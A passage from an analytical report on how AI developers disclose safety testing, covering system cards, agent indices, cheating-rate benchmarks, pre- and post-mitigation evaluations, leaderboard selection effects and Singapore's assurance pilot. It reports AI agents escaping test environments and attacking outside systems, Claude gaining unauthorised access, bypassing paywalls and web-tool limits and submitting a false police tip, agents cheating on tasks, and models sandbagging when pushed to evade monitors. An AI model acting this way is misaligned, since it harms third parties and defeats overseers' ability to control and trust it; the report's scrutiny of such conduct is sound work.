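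The explanations also depend on labels that the developer controls. If "experimental" and "not frontier" models do not need a card at release, a company can postpone or avoid publishing one by choosing the label. GPT-4.1 may well have posed little new risk, but without a card, readers had to take OpenAI's word for it.

The gaps are much larger for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents, only four of which had their own system cards. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25, and there was no sign of independent testing for 23. Only one of the five Chinese agents had any published safety framework or compliance standard, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

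Many of these agents run on models that do have system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the update of the index, said that developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the underlying model while disclosing little about the agent built on top. That matters because an agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what it does. A bad answer in a chat window may only mislead someone, but an agent running on the same model could act on it.

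According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries about their products. Only 23% had responded by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Some blanks may therefore reflect tests that a company ran but never mentioned. But we would normally expect a company with good results to add them to a public index when invited, so an unanswered request counts slightly more against a company than ordinary silence.

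### Are the companies that disclose more any safer?

Indices based on published documents cannot show whether a company's models behave safely, because a well-documented company scores well either way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to go beyond the documents by having experts compare what companies say with what they do. Its reviewers concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". However, the experts worked from public materials and companies' survey answers (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*), so the grades are not an independent measure of how the models behave.

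Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, comes closer. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes every result. In one test, it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

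The table lists the cheating rates alongside the White House scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for older and lower-ranked models.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Share of runs in which its models cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
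| Google | 77% | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

At first sight, the companies that documented more have models that cheat less. Judged by their best models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank in the same order in both columns, and xAI, which was near the bottom of the transparency index, does much worse than all three.

But three companies can come in only six orders, so the first three would match by luck one time in six. The match also depends on which models one compares. Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, Google's best performer, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7. Google's best and worst models differ by 55 percentage points, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. A company-wide disclosure score cannot predict a particular model's behaviour when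 models from the same company vary this much.

The rates are also imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which overlaps with the rates of models ranked above it. A different test would have produced a different order. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

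Timing is also a problem, because the White House scores cover documents from 2024 and the cheating rates cover models from late 2026. Even a strong correlation would not show that disclosure makes models safer, because a developer with plenty of money and staff can both train its models not to cheat and write long reports about them.

Low rates don't show that a model is safe either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

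The comparison slightly supports the view that companies that disclose more have better-behaved models. It is not a reason to prefer one company's model over another's, especially when results for the individual models are available.

### What candour cost Anthropic

A developer that searches for its own failures and reports them can look worse than one that never searches, as Anthropic's 2026 disclosures illustrate.

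In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI later said its teams had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the public knows much less about the earlier breakouts.

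Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes how the news prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public versions, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour.

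That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case. In August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident in further transcripts. It had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. The number of incidents Anthropic could report had depended on how thoroughly it searched, and it might not have found the fourth without the work for METR.

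Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers behaviour the company considers much less serious. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact had been minimal and that it had notified every agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

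One of the organisations soon identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performed them. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

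The coverage was harsh. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted the police's reminder about "real victims, grieving families" in its headline, and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, described the police as furious. ABC News was still covering the story three days after Anthropic's report. These stories centred on the false tip, although an agent running commands on somebody else's server is arguably more worrying. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.

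Some of this criticism was about the delay, and the police had good reason to want to know sooner. Mitchell reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so most of the delay came from not noticing it. The headlines do not prove that Anthropic lost customers or influence. But its rivals could see that a developer that had never searched would have had no delay to explain and would not have angered the police.

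The press rarely noticed when companies missed their emissions targets in 2020. Anthropic, by contrast, drew attention to failures that few outsiders could have traced to it. Hugging Face noticed that somebody was attacking its systems, but a police department that receives a false tip has no obvious way to tell that a language model wrote it.

### What the silence of rivals implies

A rival that reported no such incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may have found some and kept quiet. Suppose that 8 of 16 similar developers had an incident of this kind, 4 of those 8 searched their records and found it, and 2 of those 4 published what they found. Six of the 14 silent developers would then have had an incident. The chance that a silent developer had one would be 43%, only slightly lower than the 50% a reader would have assumed before any disclosures.

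A developer's silence about incidents would be more reassuring if it described how it had searched for them. "We scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse" is evidence, even though the company did the scanning itself. A developer that has published neither incidents nor a description of a search has given readers almost no evidence about whether incidents occurred.

Anthropic's reports may even be a reason to think worse of its rivals. All four of its hacking incidents happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, and any other developer that used that partner could have had the same faulty connection. OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside systems during cybersecurity testing, so the problem was not unique to Claude. But a developer that runs few demanding tests gives its models fewer chances to escape from one. A smaller company's clean record might therefore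 be accurate, yet provide little evidence of how its models would behave if it tested them as hard.

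## What do published AI safety tests leave out?

A developer can publish hundreds of pages and still leave out the comparison readers most need, between a model's test results with and without safeguards. Either result can mislead on its own. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. A pre-mitigation test measures what the model can do without them, and a post-mitigation test measures what a user can get from the protected version.

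### Tests before and after safeguards

Suppose two models face the same 100 dangerous questions. Without safeguards, model A can answer 80 of them and model B can answer 5. A's safeguards block 95% of requests and B's block 20%, so with safeguards on, each model gives four useful answers on average. A post-mitigation test would score them equally. But if somebody bypassed the safeguards or stole the model weights, A would give 80 useful answers and B only 5. Pre-mitigation results can also be misleading, because two models that can each answer 80 questions get the same score even if one's safeguards block nearly every request and the other's block almost none.

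Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found both patterns in models then on the market. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the released models to answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

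| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but knew much less. Because 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers, small differences between the three more cautious models mean little. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, calls the exercise a proof of concept and not a formal safety evaluation.

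Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' reports and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1 and gave scores for each version. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused, and gave no results for the version with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and wrote that refusals had increased without giving a rate. Results without safeguards would have been especially useful for Gemini 1.5 because Google let customers retrain it on their own data, which can remove safeguards.

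Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1. Meta reported that the model gave no meaningful help to malicious users but did not specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon even without safeguards, its refusals hardly matter to the decision to release it, so a developer might consider that one good result enough. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests still show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more capable successor.

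A developer's reply that its model is too weak to be dangerous has also become less useful as models have improved. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Neither company can make that argument in those areas, so the case for releasing each model depends on its safeguards.

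### From a score to a conclusion

Readers also need to know why a score implies that a model is safe enough to release. The reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued in the first half of 2025 mostly did not explain this. For example, OpenAI published four biology tests of o3, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and it did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

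Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant. The companies' conclusions could have been correct, but outsiders had little way to check them.

A low score may also mean the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of research tasks, although METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from an older version of Sonnet. Anthropic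 said the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why they differed so much.

The system cards of September 2026 are better in several ways. Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at the first level could help a person with basic training make a known weapon. A model at the second could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at the first level but not the second, and admits some uncertainty. It says Fable 5.1, the public version, will have the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Readers can therefore follow the reasoning from the danger to the safeguards, which was often impossible in 2025.

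OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also clearer about which safeguards were in place. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, without the extra filters that protect the model in public use, and it notes that the tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. It later corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly.

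The most important conclusions still depend on judgements that outsiders cannot easily check. No single score shows whether a model could replace a rare expert on weapons. Many tests have also become too easy for models, so they can no longer show that a model is safe. Anthropic's inconclusive test on influence campaigns is one example.

Low scores have also become harder to trust. OpenAI has found models reasoning about how a test will be graded or monitored. When it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it does this unprompted. They do mean that a low score for a dangerous capability needs other supporting evidence. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures does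 not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Researchers came close to counting developers' unpublished tests on one public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Its users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the leaderboard converts the votes into a score for each model. The scores measure which answers people prefer, not how safe a model is, but the leaderboard offers a rare view of how developers select results.

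Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected random samples of Chatbot Arena contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies were behind the unnamed models. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Chatbot Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of all the versions they submitted, so a company could test many, release the one that scored best and leave the others unreported.

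Part of the benefit is luck, because even identical models receive slightly different votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that were good at different things, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

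The margins of error give a rough idea of how much luck alone could add to a score. Each copy of the small model had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, a company that submitted two identical models and kept the better score would gain about 6 points on average, and one that submitted 27 would gain about 21. Four times as many votes would halve the gain.

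Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced larger figures, but they report it inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The leaderboard's operator objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. It also argues that they confused picking a lucky score, which misleads readers, with using the votes to find a better model, which teaches the company something real.

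Arena, which runs the leaderboard, estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new users voted on the released model. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error. It also denied favouring large companies, saying it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes.

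Arena's objection to the size of the simulated gain is persuasive, and the overlapping scores are what one would expect from identical models. But a company that can choose between two equally good models will still publish the higher score, so the overlap does not resolve the complaint about selection. The software developer Simon Willison similarly thought Arena's first reply skipped over how companies could pick the best of dozens of models and quietly drop the rest. Singh and some of the other researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

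Selection could do more harm in a system card than on Chatbot Arena, because a safety score in a system card usually isn't updated after release, while new votes on Chatbot Arena gradually correct a lucky score. If a developer ran a safety test on several late versions of a model and released the one that scored best, some of that version's apparent safety would be luck. The developer would need to retest it on new questions to find out how much.

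### What outsiders test and developers do not

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps in developers' reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports, issued at model release, with 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

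The researchers' method of finding outside evaluations probably exaggerates the gap. They searched for studies of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a paper on bias was likely to cover bias in detail, but they scored developers' reports on all seven topics, including those the developer had ignored. The comparison shows that detailed information exists outside the companies, but not that a typical outside evaluator would cover more topics than a developer.

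Developers' reporting on environmental impact declined sharply. The average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the first figure covers only four models. Reporting on bias also fell, but more erratically, and it recovered somewhat in the last quarter studied. Companies had published environmental figures before, so a lack of methods cannot explain the decline. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said the subject had become touchy and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies often run these evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business measures or meet a regulatory requirement.

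These were two of only ten interviews, too few to show how common such motives are. The interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, such as shortages of staff and good tests. Reuel and colleagues attribute much of the missing reporting on privacy and working conditions to a lack of reliable methods.

Independent researchers can ask a model thousands of questions to look for bias, but they cannot observe how much electricity its training used or what the company paid its data workers, because only the company has that information. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation work, and few outside studies covered it.

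Readers can therefore infer little about a report's contents from its existence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can copy. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters of the cards had safety-specific fields. But many safety sections gave general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing a test or a failure. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

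### Withheld research and internal models

AI companies do not publish all of their results. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks, but it did not publish what it found. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, including by delaying some papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers said the company had resisted releasing work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish under the new rules.

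A similar dispute arose at OpenAI over research on AI's economic effects. Wired reported in December 2025 that an economist had left after warning colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm. OpenAI said that the team did rigorous work and also studied where AI might cause disruption. Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources. Outsiders cannot read the unpublished studies, so they cannot judge whether the companies held them back because they were unflattering, commercially sensitive or weak.

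Readers also learn little about the models that developers use internally. By the time a system card appears, the company's staff may have used the model for months, including to write code and help train the next one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research could tamper with safety studies, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

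California's law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's code of practice asks them to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. They propose that developers report, among other things, how long internal models typically run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitoring.

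Some of these details could help competitors or people trying to evade the monitoring, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They accept that a company would still fear that those reviewers will dislike what they see.

OpenAI has partly done this with Astra. Before releasing the model, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the system card's section on internal use, OpenAI reports that it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and paused work that did not meet the new rules. The section leaves out how much work OpenAI paused and how long that work had gone on without the protections. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after its agents had attacked Hugging Face,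 so the public learned about the controls only after the attack.

### Templates and checklists

One remedy is to agree on what every report should contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing how an evaluation was done. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

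Researchers scored 20 existing reports from 2023 to 2025 against a reporting template, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. A report could still score 2 on the review item if it openly said that nobody had reviewed its work and explained why.

| Report | Average score | Evaluators' access | How evaluators were chosen and paid |
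|---|---|---|---|
| Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 | 1.44 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's o1 system card | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 model card | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's report on o1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's paper on R1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 reports | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports did not mention the evaluators' access to the model, and 17 did not mention how the evaluators were chosen or paid. METR's low score shows that independent evaluators leave out context too. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 ranked first, but Bowen and colleagues criticised it, among other reports, for testing only the protected model, so a report can describe its methods well and still omit an important test.

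Publishing the questions from chemical and biological tests could help somebody make a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), offers a compromise in which evaluators keep dangerous questions secret but still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish harmless examples. The ministry also recommends reporting margins of error. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a score of 87% does not show that another model is better.

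STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, applies the same idea to chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard includes a short template. A report that followed STREAM would address many of the criticisms of the 2025 system cards.

Checklists mainly improve how developers describe the tests they choose to report. A developer could complete every item for those tests and still leave out the ones that went badly. Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for Chatbot Arena, which would permanently publish the score of every model a company submits. Arena could enforce that rule because it runs the contests and knows about every submission. Nobody is in that position for the tests that developers run on their own computers.

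## What can be learned from published case studies of AI testing?

A hospital's report summariser or an airport's chatbot depends on the organisation's own documents, software and rules as well as on an underlying model, so it can fail in ways that the model's system card does not cover. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test finished applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, and the participants came from nine jurisdictions. In July 2025, the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

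An outside firm tested every application, so the case studies should be stronger evidence than companies' self-reports for the Hiroshima process, but none of the seven pilot studies compared below reports a failure rate.

### How an application becomes a case study

The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* reports that companies entered the pilot by expressing interest. Some were probably proud of their application, and others may have been worried enough about theirs to want help. The list of participants does not show how many companies considered joining but decided against it.

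The application also had to be live or about to go live. Sixteen of the 17 were already in use, though seven of those were only in beta or open to selected users. A company that had built a chatbot, found it unreliable and abandoned it could not enter it. The comparison of antidepressant trials had a similar gap, because it covered only drugs that regulators approved. The rule about live applications has a good purpose, since testers would learn little about real applications from a demonstration that nobody intends to use.

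Each deployer then decided which risks mattered most, and the pilot tested only some of them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a chatbot that Fourtitude built to answer customers' questions for utilities and government agencies. Fourtitude's priorities were that the chatbot avoid racial, cultural or religious offence, answer accurately, and be friendly and easy to use. The testing firm AIDX tested only for offensive and unsafe answers, so the published study includes no test of whether the chatbot gave customers the right information.

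According to the AI Verify Foundation, the Sandbox added the condition that each application should make "a net new contribution" to the organisers' body of knowledge. This is sensible for a programme meant to find new methods, but it makes ordinary cases less likely to be included. A tenth test of the same kind of chatbot by the same method would add little to a handbook, but researchers would need repeated tests of ordinary applications to estimate how often such applications fail. The organisers do not seem to apply the condition very strictly, since the 2026 studies include several more customer service and internal chatbots.

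Deployers can also choose who tests them. In the pilot, some deployers and testing firms paired up on their own, and the AI Verify Foundation matched others. In the Sandbox, the foundation introduces the two sides, and they choose partners "based on commercial discussions". Testing firms join partly to meet customers and demonstrate their skills, so they have little reason to press a client to publish an embarrassing result. They still have a reason to look for faults, because a test that found none would do little to promote their methods.

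Testing in the sandbox lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants therefore have to plan to publish before they know the results, and the pilot produced a study for each of its 17 applications. Drug companies had much more freedom when they could leave a failed trial out of the journals. But a company in the pilot could still publish a study without the results.

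### Seven studies from the pilot

The studies are most informative about how much work testing takes. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) covers a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages. Advai, the tester, spent 137 hours on the testing, 115 of them on human evaluation. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) covers a chatbot for visitors to Changi Airport. One of the two testers and the airport's operator each spent about 50 hours on that tester's part of the work, and the developer needed roughly another week to connect the chatbot to the testing system.

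Some published case studies report how much time or money testing took. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) reports that Tookitaki, which sells software that helps banks investigate possible money laundering, spent about 30 hours preparing its assistant for testing, and that the testing firm Resaro spent about 120. The foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) puts the cloud computing cost of testing a public health chatbot at about US$221. The foundation also reports that testing Changi General Hospital's summariser took about 30 hours, and that an unnamed insurer and its tester, Verify AI, spent a total of 46 hours on a road safety chatbot, plus less than £1,000 on commercial models to write test questions.

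The table sets out what each study reports. Its counts describe these seven studies, and the pilot's other ten may be more forthcoming.

| Deployer and tester | Deployer named? | Size of the test | Numerical result | Specific failure described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate, Advai | Yes | 450 benchmark prompts, 386 written by experts, 380 generated by a model | None | No; the system "proved resilient" |
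| Changi Airport Group, PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Yes | About 27,000 adversarial prompts, and about 100 conversations per topic | None | No |
| Fourtitude, AIDX | Yes | 68 prompts from the deployer, 680 adversarial versions | A "disguised" chart | No |
| Synapxe, AIDX | Yes | About 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial ones | None | No |
| Tookitaki, Resaro | Yes | 400 case summaries, 300 queries | None | No |
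| Changi General Hospital, SoftServe | Yes | About 100 medical reports | Confidential | Yes, in words |
| Unnamed insurer, Verify AI | No | 160,000 queries | None | Yes, in words |

Several case studies leave out results that the testers had measured. Advai generated its 380 extra prompts to estimate how often the failures its experts had found would occur, but the study does not give the estimate. Resaro measured the precision of Tookitaki's assistant (how many of the facts it stated were right) and its recall (how many of the relevant facts it included), but the study gives neither figure.

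Changi General Hospital's application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when to examine the patient next. The study states that the results are confidential to the hospital and its tester, SoftServe, but it describes some problems. Extracting all the facts at once appeared much less accurate than extracting them one at a time. The application also sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. A test that checked only the recommendations would have missed those errors.

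This is useful to another hospital designing a similar test, but a doctor cannot learn from it whether the application handled 70 or 99 of the 100 reports correctly. Even a perfect score would have left some doubt, because an application with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 reports right. According to the study, 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports, and it suggests checking 1,000 to estimate accuracy in practice.

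The insurer's study is blunter about its chatbot, which gives road safety advice drawn from a public document of about 200 pages. The study calls hallucinations "frequent" and the rate at which the chatbot refused valid questions "concerning". Verify AI could see only the chatbot's final answers, and many of the answers counted as errors were refusals. Readers cannot tell whether "frequent" means 2% or 30%, or how many errors were invented driving advice, which could be dangerous, and how many were merely unhelpful.

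Verify AI did not publish a failure rate, although it had enough data to do so. Its 10,000 ordinary queries could estimate a 10% failure rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point if its judgements of each answer were reliable. Those judgements may have been uncertain, because Verify AI found hallucinations hard to confirm without seeing which passages the chatbot had retrieved, but it could still have published a rate with a warning.

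The insurer is the only unnamed deployer in the table, and its study contains the harshest findings. Anonymity may make it easier to admit failure. But Changi General Hospital described problems under its own name, and seven studies are too few to establish a pattern.

### Good reasons to leave out a score

Some testers doubted that readers would understand their numbers. PRISM Eval measures how many attempts it takes on average to make a chatbot misbehave. There is no accepted threshold for calling a public chatbot "sufficiently robust", so Changi Airport's operator had to judge the results against its own expectations. AIDX also warns that attack success rates are hard to interpret without results from other systems. This is a fair objection to publishing a single score, but if every deployer withholds its score for this reason, readers will have no scores to compare.

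AIDX makes a better argument in the Synapxe study. It scored that chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the chatbot refused an inappropriate request and steered the user somewhere safe, and 1 meant it gave the user exactly what they asked for. AIDX warns that a score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. For example, if 97.5% of answers scored 5 and the other 2.5% scored 1, the average would be 4.9. In a test of 1,200 prompts, roughly the number AIDX used, 30 answers would have scored 1. AIDX could have avoided this problem by publishing the number of answers at each score, which would have given readers more information than an average or no figure.

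The Fourtitude study presents a chart comparing the chatbot with the underlying model as evidence that the chatbot's extra safeguards made it safer. But the study also describes the chart as a "disguised illustration" of the results, so readers cannot use it to measure the improvement. AIDX planned to delete the test data and results when the project ended, which protects the client's information but would make the claim hard to check later.

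### The Sandbox in 2026

The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That total appears to include the 17 from the pilot, because the latest group contained 13. The newer applications include a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up drug doses and another that offers emotional support to children. The foundation names the deployer for 12 of the 13.

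The 13 case studies are not independent samples of the companies that use AI. Changi General Hospital and the technology company NCS had both taken part in the pilot, and Fourtitude seems to have returned with a different tester. Three testing firms, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, handled eight of the 13 applications. If several studies recommend the same method, it may be because the same firm wrote them.

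Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* summarises one of the 13, a test of a legal question-answering system built by the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro checked whether the system's answers were correct and complete, whether it could leak its confidential instructions, and whether it answered consistently when questions contained typing errors or were worded differently. The summary explains why general-purpose test questions work badly in law. For example, a newer court decision can overturn an older one, and a small change in how a question is framed can change the right answer. The summary gives no scores, much like the pilot studies, but the other 12 may differ.

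### What the organisers wanted to learn

The pilot's organisers "sought no access to the actual results" of the tests, so the missing scores are not a failure by the pilot's own standards. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* states that the main objective was to "surface and codify emerging norms" for testing applications. The organisers wanted to know how deployers thought about risk, how testers designed their tests and what went wrong. A promise of confidentiality probably also helped persuade a hospital and an insurer to let outsiders examine their systems.

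The pilot made some progress toward that objective. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, credits the pilot as "a rich source of insights", along with a public consultation with more than 60 companies. Participants had also asked for a way to accredit testing firms, and Singapore announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they called for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Until such standards exist, published failure rates may be less comparable than they look.

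### Legal AI companies that withdrew

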